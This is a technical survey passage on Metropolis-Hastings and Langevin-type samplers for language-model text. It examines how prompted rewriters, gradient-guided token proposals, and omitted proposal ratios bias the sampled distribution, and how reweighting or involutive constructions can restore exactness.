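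But a neutrally worded prompt does not make two rewrites equally probable. If the model ignored the previous answer and wrote a fresh one, it would still write common answers more often than rare ones. The proposal would then be reversible with respect to p instead of symmetric. If the target ratio used the true value of p, the chain would sample from f · p², and if it used the judge's score s instead, the chain would sample from f · p · s (own derivation).

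The judge's scores also make the target hard to identify. Two answers can differ in probability by a factor of a million, while scores from 1 to 10 differ by at most a factor of 10. If the judge compares answers in pairs, its ratios around a loop of three answers may not multiply to 1, in which case no target distribution matches them (own derivation).

Gu and colleagues found the neutral prompt too slow and replaced it with a directed one. The new prompt gives the length of the current answer and asks the model to add or delete the number of words by which it misses the target. If n(x'|x) is the proposal probability under the neutral prompt and d(x'|x) under the directed one, they write the acceptance probability as

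[n(x'|x) / d(x'|x)] · min(1, π(x')/π(x))

They assert that the first factor is at most 1, which would make the remaining part an upper bound, and they use this bound to decide whether to accept a proposal.

The assertion cannot be true in general (own derivation). The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 under each prompt, so n can be at or below d for every output only if the two prompts give identical distributions. The full formula would not have made the chain faster either. Wherever it gives a valid probability, multiplying it by d(x'|x) gives n(x'|x) · min(1, π(x')/π(x)), which is how often the chain already made that move under the neutral prompt. All of the speedup therefore comes from dropping the factor.

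Edits made with the directed prompt are also nearly impossible to reverse. If the required length is 50 words and the current answer has 60, the model may delete too few words and produce 54. The next prompt then asks for four more deletions, so the model will almost never restore the 60-word answer. An exact acceptance rule would therefore reject most of the corrections that make the method work (own derivation).

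On news summaries, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced the exact required length 7.7% of the time when it received only a length instruction, and 100% of the time with the full method, which used up to five steps and 16 parallel samples. Overlap with the reference summaries did not change. The table shows the results with one sample per step.

| Method | Exact length | Average miss in words |
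|---|---|---|
| Length instruction only | 7.7% | 3.88 |
| Independent new answers, keeping the best | 38.8% | 1.18 |
| Chain with the neutral prompt | 40.2% | 1.47 |
| Chain with the directed prompt | 93.3% | 0.14 |

The chain with the neutral prompt did about as well as independent answers, so nearly all of the improvement comes from telling the model how many words to add or delete.

None of these figures measures the distribution of the outputs. The score f is infinite at the required number of words, so the sampler always accepts the first proposal of that length and stops. The judge's scores affect only which proposals it accepts before then. If two summaries of the right length are equally probable under p, but the directed prompt leads to one of them three times as often, the program will output that one three times as often (own derivation).

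The baseline of independent answers, by contrast, can sample exactly. If the model writes fresh answers until one has the required length, that answer follows p restricted to texts of that length (own derivation). When Gu and colleagues allowed up to 100 steps, Llama 3.1 needed 18.6 steps on average with independent answers and reached the exact length in 95.3% of cases. With the directed prompt, it needed 2.4 steps on average and reached the exact length in 100% of cases. For a user who needs the correct proportions, the exact method therefore takes about eight times as many steps.

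### When the rewriter's own distribution acts as a prior

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, sample plain-English hypotheses that explain data, for example that a sequence of four integers belongs to class 1 if its sum is even. Llama-3-70B-Instruct predicts labels from a hypothesis x, and the likelihood L(x) measures how well the predictions fit the data. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to the prior probability of x times L(x).

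At each step, the model receives the current hypothesis, ten training examples and its own predictions for them, and writes a revised hypothesis. The program accepts the revision with probability

min(1, L_B(x') / L_B(x))

where L_B is the likelihood on those ten examples. The rule contains neither the prior nor the proposal ratio, because both require probabilities that the program cannot compute. Zhang and colleagues say that this breaks exact detailed balance, and describe the chain as targeting a distribution close to the posterior.

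How close the sampler comes to its target depends on the rewriter. If the rewriter is reversible with respect to its own distribution μ and the program uses all the data in every test, then by the μ·w result the chain samples from μ(x) · L(x), so μ acts as the prior (own derivation). Zhang and colleagues define their prior as the model's distribution over hypotheses when it receives a neutral starting prompt. If μ were equal to that distribution, the two omissions would cancel and the rule would be exact, but the method does not ensure that they are equal.

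One reason to expect a difference is that the rewriter is given the labels. If it drew hypotheses exactly from the posterior for the ten examples, the correct rule would accept every proposal, but the sampler's actual test would count the same examples a second time. In the classification tasks, each wrong prediction divides the likelihood by 19, so counting it twice would divide a hypothesis's weight by 361 (own derivation).

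Testing on ten examples at a time has the opposite effect. Suppose one rule fits all 100 training examples and another fails on ten of them, and the rewriter proposes each from the other equally often. The better rule's full likelihood is 19¹⁰ times the other's, or about 6 × 10¹² times. But a random batch of ten contains none of the failures 33% of the time, and the program then always accepts the worse rule. Averaged over batches, it accepts the worse rule 35% of the time and always accepts the better one. In the long run, the better rule makes up only 74% of the samples (own derivation). The claim that a hypothesis never degrades once it is strong is therefore too optimistic, although a good rewriter will seldom propose the worse rule when it sees no errors.

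Zhang and colleagues compared their sampler with a version that skips the acceptance test and accepts every revision. Both used ten chains of 20 steps and averaged the predictions of the final hypotheses. Accuracy on the even-sum task was 97.2% with the test and 75.0% without it, and mean squared error on linear regression was 0.88 with the test and 2.09 without it. The size of the accuracy difference is uncertain because the same sampler, again with ten chains, scored 90.6% in the main results and 75.6% in a separate experiment on the number of chains, each averaged over three runs. Its regression errors were more consistent, at 1.00 and 0.66 in those two experiments. Rejecting bad revisions probably helps, but accuracy cannot show whether the hypotheses appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

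Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) avoid counting the data twice in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. Their models predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, from the answers to a few human-readable questions, such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient. The sampler removes one question, prompts a language model for a replacement, and accepts or rejects it.

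Feng and colleagues first consider two simpler schemes. If the language model receives no data, one can treat its proposals as draws from the prior. The prior then cancels, and the acceptance ratio is the ratio of likelihoods. This is valid, but most proposals will be irrelevant. If the model receives all the data and one treats its proposals as draws from the posterior, the acceptance ratio is always 1, so the sampler accepts every proposal, including bad ones.

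Their method lies between the two. At each update, they split the data at random, show the language model one part, S, and test the suggestion on the rest, R. If the model draws its suggestions from the posterior given S, its proposal probability is proportional to prior × likelihood of S. Dividing the full posterior by this leaves only the likelihood of R given S, so the acceptance ratio is

(likelihood of R given S under the new question) / (likelihood of R given S under the old question)

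The sampler doesn't need the language model's probabilities, but the cancellation relies on the model being a consistent Bayesian reasoner. Feng and colleagues say this is at best approximately true.

The prompt also helps by leaving out the question that the sampler is about to replace. For a given split and set of other questions, the model therefore draws from the same distribution whatever the old question was. Such proposals are always reversible, so the kind of error that loops cause cannot arise within a single update (own derivation). It can arise between updates if the model's proposals for different splits and different remaining questions do not fit one prior. Masked language models have the same problem when their predictions for different positions fit no joint distribution. The rewriter of Zhang and colleagues lacks the protection within a single update because its prompt contains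 the hypothesis that it revises.

Feng and colleagues also prove that, under regularity conditions, the chain concentrates on the sets of questions that predict best as the number of independent data points grows, even if the language model's proposals are inconsistent, meaning that they fit no prior. This is plausible because the likelihood ratio between a better and a worse set grows exponentially with the amount of data and eventually outweighs any fixed bias in the proposals. The result does not guarantee that the chain samples sets in the correct proportions for a finite dataset. It also does not carry over to a reward-tilted target, because β and the reward stay fixed and so cannot grow to outweigh the bias.

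### Stating the omitted factor

Deng and colleagues state explicitly what their acceptance rule leaves out. They use rewritten mathematics problems to train a second model, the solver, and want problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Their target is the reward-tilted distribution p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p is the distribution of problems that a frozen language model writes from scratch. The solver answers each problem nine times, and the reward r is highest when about half of the answers agree.

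The program accepts a rewritten problem with probability min(1, exp((r(x') − r(x))/β)). Deng and colleagues state that an exact rule would also need the factor

p(x') · q(x|x') / (p(x) · q(x'|x))

They add that it cancels only if the rewriter is reversible with respect to p, which nobody has established for their rewriter, and that symmetry would not be enough. A symmetric rewriter would remove the q terms but leave p(x')/p(x), so the chain would sample from exp(r/β) alone (own derivation). Symmetry would have been the right condition for the length-control method, because its acceptance test already contains the whole target ratio.

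The rewriting prompt gives good reason to doubt reversibility with respect to p. It lists five strategies: generalize the problem, add a condition that interacts with the existing ones, ask for an input given the output, change what the problem asks for, or swap a concept for its counterpart, such as a sum for a product. A second swap can undo the first, but no strategy removes a condition or goes from three dimensions to two. In a made-up example, the rewriter adds a condition with probability 0.3 and removes one with probability 0.01, while each additional condition divides a problem's probability under p by five. If all rewards are equal, a problem with one more condition is a fifth as likely under the target, but the chain visits it 30 times as often in the long run (own derivation).

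Each problem goes through at most five proposed rewrites, which is much too few for the chain to get that far. Short runs limit the drift towards complicated problems, but they leave the result dependent on the starting problems. Deng and colleagues prove that the solver learns robustly if the problems come from the exact target. They describe this assumption as an idealization that running the chain for longer would not fulfil.

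The reward estimates are another source of error. With nine answers, one changed answer can move the reward by 0.22, which at β = 0.1 changes a problem's weight by a factor of 9 (own calculation). The program stores the estimate when it accepts a problem. Even with the missing factor restored, the chain would therefore sample in proportion to p(x) times the average of exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the noisy estimate, which favours problems whose estimates vary. A problem that scores 0 or 0.89 with equal chances would get about 43 times the weight of one that always scores 0.44, although both have the same average reward (own derivation).

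For training, the method appears useful anyway. The average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with and without the rewriting chain, was as follows.

| Solver | With the chain | Fresh problems only |
|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 28.30% | 27.50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.57% | 45.68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.60% | 51.78% |

For Qwen3-4B, the share of problems in the desired difficulty range rose from 51% to 69%. Deng and colleagues point out that this share comes from the same solver answers that the program used to select the problems, so it is not an independent measure of difficulty.

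The comparison also does not show whether the gain comes from rewriting or from selection. A control could separate the two by having the frozen model write a completely new problem instead of rewriting an existing one, then applying the same acceptance test. With fresh proposals from p, the missing factor is 1, as shown earlier, so the only remaining sources of error would be the noisy rewards and the short runs (own derivation). If this control trained the solver as well as the rewriting chain did, the program could drop the rewriting prompt and the bias it introduces.

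### Measuring whether rewrites satisfy detailed balance

Several of these arguments would be stronger if prompted language models were reversible. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) proposes that they can be, and tests the idea on agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to move from one state to the next. It estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each state leads to each other state. One agent uses GPT-5 nano to generate words under a constraint. The paper tests this agent with a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. In a reversible chain, such a function exists, and the difference between its values at two states gives the logarithm of the ratio between the forward and backward transition probabilities. For a second agent, IdeaSearchFitter, the paper checks the balance equation directly. It also constructs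 a third agent to show that detailed balance need not hold when the states have no specific meaning.

If the measurements support detailed balance for an agent, a chain that accepts that agent's proposals on the function w alone samples from μ·w. Reversibility does not imply symmetry or make μ equal to a particular prior or base distribution, so the assumption of Gu and colleagues and the cancellation that Deng and colleagues describe would each need separate evidence. A measured potential would be more useful because its differences could supply the missing proposal ratio directly, but only for states that the measurements cover (own derivation).

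Whether detailed balance holds also depends on how the states are defined. The rewriting program discussed earlier tends to cycle through formal, plain and chatty text, so detailed balance fails for these three states. If one records only whether a text is formal, there are two states, and detailed balance holds because the chain must in the long run enter the formal state as often as it leaves it (own derivation). An agent that groups many texts into one state can pass the test in the same way, but an acceptance rule for whole texts needs detailed balance between individual texts.

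Counting also works much better for short outputs than for long ones. Single words recur often enough to allow comparison of transitions in both directions, but a model that rewrites a paragraph may never produce the same paragraph twice. If 1,000 rewrites of x' never produce x, the reverse probability could still be anything up to about 0.003. Measuring a reverse probability of 10⁻⁶ to within about 10% would take about 100 million rewrites of a single text (own calculation). The result would also hold only for the model, prompt and temperature used, because changing any of these changes the proposal.

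## Gradient-guided token changes without an acceptance test

A sampler can also choose new tokens by calculating the direction in which the target's probability rises. The program can compute the whole proposal ratio for some proposals of this kind, but not for most prompted rewrites. Several published samplers still accept every proposal, and how far their distributions end up from the target depends partly on a step size.

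### Ranking replacements with a gradient

A neural language model converts each token into a vector before it processes the text, and its output is differentiable in those vectors. A program can therefore compute the gradient of log π(x) with respect to the vector xᵢ at position i, written gᵢ(x) here. The unknown constant Z does no harm, because its logarithm has gradient zero. If the sampler replaces xᵢ with the vector v of another token, log π changes by approximately

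gᵢ(x) · (v − xᵢ)

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every token at every position. Scoring each replacement exactly would take about a million passes for a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 (own calculation).

The estimate is reliable only near the current token, so Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, add a penalty for distance. At each position, their discrete Langevin proposal draws v with probability proportional to

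exp(½ gᵢ(x) · (v − xᵢ) − ‖v − xᵢ‖² / (2η))

where η is the step size. A small η makes distant tokens improbable. The sampler draws all positions independently, so it can change many tokens in one step. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the distance term in an experiment with a small model of handwritten digits, the acceptance rate fell from 51% to 0.005%.

The reverse probability requires the gradient at x', because the reverse move starts there. Zhang and colleagues count two gradients and two evaluations of log π per step with the acceptance test, and one gradient without it. But a program that stores its results computes only one new gradient per step, even with the test. If it accepts x', it needs the gradient at x' for the next step anyway, and if it rejects x', it still has the gradient at x. The test therefore adds little computation beyond that spent on rejected proposals (own derivation).

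### What the uncorrected chain samples from

With the factor ½ in the proposal, the chain almost satisfies detailed balance without an acceptance test. If the gradient estimate were exact, the weight of x' as a proposal from x would be √(π(x')/π(x)) times a factor that depends only on the distance between the two texts. Multiplying this weight by π(x) gives √(π(x)π(x')) times the same factor, which is equal in both directions. Only the proposal's normalizing sum, S(x), differs between the texts, so the uncorrected chain would sample from a distribution proportional to S(x) · π(x).

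Zhang and colleagues prove this result for log-quadratic targets, in which log π is a quadratic function of the token vectors. For these targets the gradient estimate is wrong, but by the same amount in both directions. Since keeping the current text has weight 1, the chance of keeping it is 1/S(x). The chain therefore samples from

π(x) / (chance that a step leaves x unchanged)

up to a constant (own derivation). A text that changes in half of all steps appears 1.8 times too often relative to one that changes in a tenth of them.

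As η shrinks, every text becomes almost certain to stay unchanged and the bias disappears. Zhang and colleagues bound the summed absolute error over all texts by

C · exp(−1/(2η) − λ/2)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of quadratic terms. Their proof takes the smallest squared distance between two texts as 1. They set C to the sum of the target's unnormalized weights, which cannot be right in general. If each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere, one can divide all the weights by 1,000 without changing the target or the sampler, and the bound would still become 1,000 times smaller. With the number of possible texts as C, the bound does hold for the total variation distance when η is small (own derivation). The bias still vanishes in the limit, but for text the corrected bound is uninformative unless η is tiny.

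Neural language models are not log-quadratic. For general targets, Zhang and colleagues' bound has an extra term that grows with the gradient's deviation from a linear function, and shrinking the step does not remove it. The reason is that the forward and reverse weights differ by the factor

exp(½ (g(x) + g(x')) · (x' − x))

which estimates π(x')/π(x) from the average of the slopes at the two ends. This is exact if the slope changes evenly between them. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with a single variable that can be −1 or 1, where log π has slope zero at both values but different heights. If the heights differ by 2, one value should be 7.4 times as probable as the other, yet the uncorrected chain spends equal time at both for every step size (own derivation). With more texts, the estimated ratios may also fail Kolmogorov's criterion, and then the product formula no longer applies.

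### Small steps and fixed distances

Reducing the step size η makes token changes less frequent but does not make them smaller, because any two different one-hot vectors have a squared distance of 2. The step size therefore multiplies the weight of every replacement by the same factor, e^(−1/η). For a text of twenty tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a gradient of zero, an average step changes 14 tokens at η = 0.1. At η = 0.05, the text changes once in about 485 steps, and at η = 0.04 once in about 72,000 (own calculation).

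Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, prove that for log-quadratic targets, the time to convergence grows at least in proportion to exp(c/(2η)) as the step size η shrinks, where c depends on the smallest distance between two tokens. Halving the step size squares this factor. They conclude that using a small step without an acceptance test is infeasible in practice.

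Their toy language model shows both effects. It has five binary tokens in a ring, each tending to agree with its neighbours. The target is log-quadratic, so one can compute exactly which distribution the uncorrected discrete Langevin chain samples from (own derivation).

| Step size η | Steps that change the text | Total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 0.012 |
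| 0.25 | 0.14% | 0.0002 |

An acceptance test that used only the target ratio, without the proposal probabilities, would be much worse here than no test. By the μ·π result, the program would then sample from S(x) · π(x)², and at η = 0.5 the distance would rise from 0.012 to 0.40.

For targets that are not log-quadratic, a better estimate than the gradient can remove the bias. Gissler, Saremi and Bach (2026), in *Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms*, study binary variables and note that an earlier general error bound for the uncorrected sampler does not vanish as the step shrinks. They replace the gradient with a score based on the actual change in log π when each variable flips, and prove that the error then vanishes as the step shrinks, provided the variables interact weakly. The convergence speed they prove is no better than that of Gibbs sampling, which has no bias, although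 in small experiments the new sampler was often faster at moderate step sizes. For text, such a score would require a model run for every candidate token, which the gradient was meant to avoid (own derivation).

### COLD and MuCoLa

Other samplers let the vectors move freely between the tokens. They use ordinary Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a point a short way along the gradient and adds Gaussian noise. They must then turn the result back into text, a step that *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) lists as a possible source of approximation error.

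The sampler in *COLD Decoding* (2022) works on a "soft" sequence, which holds a score for every vocabulary token at each position. After the last step, it picks actual tokens from left to right among those to which the language model gives the highest probabilities. MuCoLa, from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), moves the model's token vectors and, after every step, replaces each one with the nearest real token's vector.

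Du and colleagues explain the bias in COLD with the words "water" and "beer". Suppose the target makes them equally probable, but "beer" has near-synonyms such as "booze" close by. The continuous sampler visits the areas around both words equally often, but many points near "beer" round to one of its neighbours, so "beer" can appear several times less often than "water".

MuCoLa has a different defect, which is that its moves depend on the gradients of log π at the token vectors but not on the value of log π. Infinitely many targets have the same gradients at those points, so the sampler makes the same moves for all of them and can be correct for at most one. The uncorrected discrete Langevin chain has the same defect, as the example of the variable with two flat points showed.

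An acceptance test could not fix MuCoLa in practice because it requires the proposal probability, which is the chance that Gaussian noise lands in the region of points closest to a particular token. Calculating it means integrating over an irregular region in about a thousand dimensions, and Du and colleagues found that approximate methods barely worked beyond 100 dimensions. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) had already called MuCoLa an invalid sampler and proposed a replacement, SVS, which gives each token's region its correct total probability. But according to Du and colleagues, the scaling factors in SVS require the same kind of integral, and the SVS code leaves them out.

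### Putting the test back

Du and colleagues avoid the integral by drawing real tokens directly, as in the discrete Langevin proposal, and apply the full acceptance rule. Their first sampler, p-NCG, proposes changes at all positions at once. It sums absolute differences between vector coordinates instead of squared ones, because a few extreme coordinates otherwise caused many rejections. Near convergence, it proposes changing at most one token per step, and in about 15% of steps it proposes no change. Du and colleagues therefore switch to a second sampler, GwL, which picks one position and always proposes a different token there.

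In the toy model, MuCoLa came close to the target distribution for some step sizes but never reached it, while a simplified version of COLD ended far from it. The corrected samplers converged, but no faster than a Metropolis sampler without gradients. SVS converged fastest, since the toy model's symmetry makes the factors missing from SVS equal.

The next test used unconstrained GPT-2 on twenty-token texts. The average energy (−log π, up to a constant) of the corrected samplers' texts fell to that of ordinary GPT-2 samples, while MuCoLa's stayed higher, so MuCoLa had not reached the target. Du and colleagues conclude that the corrected samplers did reach it, but matching average energies cannot confirm this, just as they could not in the paraphrasing test by Forristal and colleagues.

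Three other tasks were to generate restaurant reviews about a given type of food, text with a given sentiment, and sentences containing three fixed words. A separate classifier measured success in the first two. Perplexity measures fluency, and lower is better.

| Sampler | Food type: success / perplexity | Sentiment: success / perplexity | Fixed words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.58 / 33.1 | 0.66 / 85.7 | 95.4 |
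| SVS | 0.92 / 13.9 | 0.84 / 32.7 | 77.2 |
| p-NCG with test | 0.96 / 6.8 | 0.92 / 39.0 | 71.5 |
| p-NCG, then GwL, with test | 0.99 / 5.2 | 0.96 / 23.6 | 55.1 |

For comparison, the human-written sentences from which the fixed words came had a perplexity of 57.4.

Du and colleagues concede that a correct sampler may not perform best in such a comparison. A biased sampler might approach its own distribution faster, or its bias might happen to compensate for a poor energy function. In their experiments, the combination of both corrected samplers had the highest success and the lowest perplexity of the four in every task, so neither advantage was large enough for MuCoLa or SVS to perform best.

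Convergence speed still mattered. On the sentiment task, p-NCG alone produced less fluent text than the biased SVS. Its perplexity was also much higher than the combined sampler's. Both samplers had the same target, so at least one had not converged after 10,000 steps (own derivation). The table also does not isolate the effect of the acceptance test, because MuCoLa and SVS also make different proposals.

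Zhang and colleagues compared the same proposal with and without the acceptance test. They masked a quarter of the words in 20 sentences and ran each sampler for 50 steps to fill the gaps, using BERT's probabilities. The overlap with real text (BLEU) was 21.82 without the test and 21.85 with it for BERT-base, and 21.28 and 21.73 for BERT-large. The diversity of the sentences was also similar. These figures are weak evidence that the bias is small, because the runs were short and the evaluation kept only the five most probable of every 25 sentences.

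The acceptance test mattered more when Zhang and colleagues used the samplers to train image models. On the Omniglot dataset of handwritten characters, the trained model's log-likelihood was −145.7 without the test and −91.1 with it (higher is better), with the same number of sampling steps. The researchers suggest that more steps or an adaptive step size might help the sampler without the test.

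### Samplers from 2025 and 2026

Recent general-purpose methods differ in whether they keep the acceptance test. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) describes the discrete Langevin proposal as usable with or without it. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) applies a Metropolis-Hastings correction in all its gradient-informed samplers for discrete spaces. Gissler and colleagues analyse versions with and without the test.

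*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) describes an algorithm that controls a language model's output without an acceptance test. It alternates between updating a response and updating a sequence of "bias tokens" that steer the next response. The target is a joint distribution over both, proportional to the language model's probability of the response given the bias tokens, times the exponential of a constraint score for the bias tokens.

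1. Starting from the current response, take one discrete Langevin step towards a higher constraint score. The result is the new sequence of bias tokens.
2. Write a new response from left to right, always choosing the token with the highest score after a penalty for distance from the bias token at that position.

After several rounds, the program returns the response that best satisfies the constraint. Pynadath and Zhang report that it satisfies constraints better than earlier methods, with comparable or better fluency, and decodes twice as fast.

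Adding an acceptance test to the Langevin step would not make this algorithm sample from the joint distribution (own derivation). The correct distribution for the bias tokens also includes the language model's probability of the current response. Pynadath and Zhang drop that probability and instead start the step from the current response. The second step picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so each sequence of bias tokens leads to exactly one response. The algorithm can therefore never produce a response that no bias sequence leads to, however probable that response is under the target.

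## Correcting or testing a chain whose proposal ratio is unavailable

The output of a sampler that ran without the proposal ratio can still give correct averages if the missing factor is known and does not vary too much. If the ratio is too hard to compute, the sampler can sometimes make an extra random choice that leads to a computable ratio.

### Reweighting the samples

Word insertion and suffix resampling can both lead to a chain that samples from |x|·π(x). If each sample is given the weight 1/|x|, the sum of the weighted values divided by the sum of the weights estimates the average under π.

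Suppose again that answers of 50 and 500 tokens should each have half the probability. Out of 1,100 samples, the faulty chain produces about 100 short answers and 1,000 long ones. Weighting each answer by 1/|x|, where |x| is its length in tokens, gives the short ones a total weight of 100/50 = 2 and the long ones 1,000/500 = 2, so each length again has half the weight. Counting each solution as 1/|x| votes also corrects a majority vote, such as the one that QAlign uses to pick its final answer (own derivation).

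Weighted samples carry less information than the same number of unweighted ones. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 1,100 samples are about as informative as 4²/0.044 ≈ 364 unweighted ones, mainly because the 100 short answers have half the total weight. Successive texts in a chain also resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size further.

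If a chain samples from h(x)·π(x) for some known function h, the share of the sample size that remains after weighting by 1/h is

1 / (average of h under π × average of 1/h under π)

When log h is roughly normally distributed under π with standard deviation s, this share is e^(−s²) (own derivation). If h is the length and s is 0.5, 78% of the sample size remains. If h contains the token probabilities of a long rewrite and s is 4, ten million samples give an effective sample size of about one. The effective sample size computed from the output can hide this problem, because the chain hardly ever visits the texts with the largest weights.

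When Dorman and colleagues reweight their tilted samples, they add 200,000 ordinary samples from the model, which make up about one in 35 of the total. These limit the weight of any text to about 35 (own calculation). All their completions had 100 tokens, so the length ratio was always 1 and the bias that varying lengths would cause could not occur.

Reweighting needs a formula for h, and there is usually no such formula if the proposals go round in loops. Reweighting also can't recover texts that a truncated word list prevents the chain from reaching.

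### An exact test for a rewriter with hidden reasoning

When a model writes some reasoning before its rewrite, the proposal probability is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written. The sampler can avoid this sum by also generating reasoning for the reverse move. Let q(z|x) be the probability that the model writes the reasoning z when the current text is x, and let r be a second distribution over reasoning texts that the sampler can draw from and evaluate. One step runs as follows.

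1. Draw the reasoning z from q(z|x).
2. Draw the new text x' from q(x'|x,z).
3. Draw reasoning z' for the way back from r(z'|x',x).
4. Accept x' with probability min(1, R), where

R = [π(x') q(z'|x') q(x|x',z') r(z|x,x')] / [π(x) q(z|x) q(x'|x,z) r(z'|x',x)]

To prove detailed balance, call the numerator B and the denominator A. If the current text has distribution π, then A is the probability that the current text is x and the program draws z, x' and z'. The program then accepts with probability min(1, B/A), so the probability that all of this happens and the move is accepted is min(A, B). Exchanging x with x' and z with z' swaps A and B, so the reverse move has the same probability. Summing over all z and z' shows that moves from x to x' are as probable as moves from x' to x (own derivation).

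The rule is exact for any r that can produce the reasoning needed, but the choice of r affects how often the sampler accepts. The ideal r(z|x,x') is the probability that the model reasoned z, given that it turned x into x'. With that choice, all terms involving z and z' cancel, and R becomes the ordinary ratio with the full sums (own derivation). In practice, one could show a language model both texts and ask it to write reasoning that leads from one to the other. If that model reasons privately first, the probability of what it writes is itself a sum over private reasoning. *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2022) handles this case by adding further layers of the same kind until it reaches one whose probabilities can be computed.

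The simplest choice is to let the rewriter reason about x' in the usual way, without seeing x, so that r(z'|x',x) = q(z'|x'). The probabilities of the reasoning then cancel, leaving

R = [π(x') q(x|x',z')] / [π(x) q(x'|x,z)]

The drawback is that z' may contain a plan for a rewrite that doesn't lead back to the old text. Suppose the model first chooses at random to shorten or lengthen the text, and the proposed text is shorter than the old one. Half the time, z' will be "shorten", which cannot lead back to the longer text, so the sampler must reject. If r is conditioned on both texts and always gives "lengthen" in this case, these rejections disappear (own derivation).

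This simple version also works when a commercial model whose probabilities are unavailable writes a plan, and an open model then writes the new text from the old text and the plan. R contains only the open model's probabilities (own derivation). The open model must give the old text a reasonable probability given x' and a fresh plan, so the method suits small edits better than free rewriting. If probabilities are unavailable for every model in the last step, none of these formulas can be computed.

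### Involutive MCMC

The proof above is an instance of a general recipe, which Neklyudov, Welling and colleagues use to describe more than a dozen samplers in *Involutive MCMC* (2020). The program pairs the current text x with some random choices v and applies a fixed map to the pair (x, v). The map must be an involution, meaning that applying it twice gives back the original pair. For texts, the acceptance ratio is the probability of the new pair divided by the probability of the old one. Continuous variables also need a Jacobian. Neklyudov and colleagues prove detailed balance for the pairs and for x alone. *Sacred and Profane* (2024) states that essentially all known reversible samplers of the Metropolis-Hastings type are special cases of this kind of scheme.

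In ordinary Metropolis-Hastings, v is the proposed text and the map swaps it with the current one. For the reasoning model, v consists of z, x' and z', and the map swaps x with x' and z with z'. Another valid map swaps the texts but keeps the reasoning, so the same z must be able to produce the move in both directions. This gives the earlier section's rule for a recorded choice. It works well if z is a position in the text and badly if z is an instruction such as "add a condition", which cannot reverse its own edit (own derivation). Neklyudov and colleagues also warn that avoiding the sum this way may make the sampler converge more slowly.

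In *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (Cusumano-Towner, Lew and Mansinghka, 2020), the user writes one program for the target, one for the random choices and one for the involution, and the Gen system computes the acceptance probability. Gen can also detect some mistakes in the specification while it runs. In one example, the sampler walks down a formula's tree to choose a random part to replace. The walk always stops at a leaf, but stops at any other node with probability 1/2. Replacing a leaf with a larger expression therefore halves the chance of stopping there in the reverse move (own derivation). This factor resembles the length ratio and is as easy to forget, but Gen includes it automatically.

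### Why two separate estimates are not enough

A programmer might instead estimate q(x'|x) and q(x|x') separately, by sampling reasoning for each direction and averaging the rewrite's probability over the samples. Each estimate is right on average, but the resulting sampler is generally not exact.

Suppose two texts, A and B, have equal target probabilities. At A, the rewriter forms one of two plans with equal probability. It writes B with probability 0.9 under the first plan and 0.1 under the second, and otherwise returns A. At B, it writes A with probability 0.5 under any plan. Both proposal probabilities are therefore 0.5, and the correct rule accepts every move. The table shows the results when the program has to estimate the probability of proposing B from A (own derivation).

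| Estimate of q(B\|A) in the acceptance rule | Chance of moving A to B | Chance of moving B to A | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| One freshly drawn plan, in both directions | 0.39 | 0.30 | 44% |
| The plan actually used from A; one drawn plan from B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| The plan actually used from A; average of two drawn plans from B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 57% |
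| Average of two plans in both directions, including the one used from A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |

The second row fails because the acceptance rule divides by q(B|A), and the average of 1/estimate differs from 1/(average estimate). With a fresh plan, 1/estimate averages 5.6 instead of the correct value, 2. With the plan that produced B, it averages 0.9 · (1/0.9) + 0.1 · (1/0.1) = 2. Lew and colleagues use a general version of this identity to estimate 1/q without bias. They note that such estimators are notorious because their variance can be infinite, which happens when the reasoning used for the estimate is drawn from a broad distribution that ignores the output.

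An unbiased ratio isn't sufficient either, as the fourth row shows. Andrieu, Yıldırım and colleagues (2021) point out in *Metropolis-Hastings with Averaged Acceptance Ratios* that averaging several valid estimates of an acceptance ratio can change the stationary distribution. They correct this by alternating between the average and its inverse, so that moves in the two directions match.

The last row uses the method that Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018) describe in *Using probabilistic programs as proposals*. To estimate the proposal probabilities, the program averages over the reasoning it used and K − 1 further draws of reasoning for the forward move, and over K new draws for the reverse move. They prove that π is stationary for every K, and the sampler approaches the one with exact probabilities as K grows. With K = 1, the method is the simple version of the reasoning formula, shown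 in the third row.

The pseudo-marginal method addresses a related problem, where only unbiased estimates of the target π(x) are available. The sampler is exact if it keeps the estimate for the current text until it accepts a new text. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (Andrieu and Roberts, 2009) explains why. The text and the random numbers used to estimate π(x) together form the state of a larger Metropolis-Hastings chain, in which the texts alone have distribution π. However, as Andrieu and colleagues note, the chain can stay at a text for a long time if the estimate it keeps for that text is far too high.

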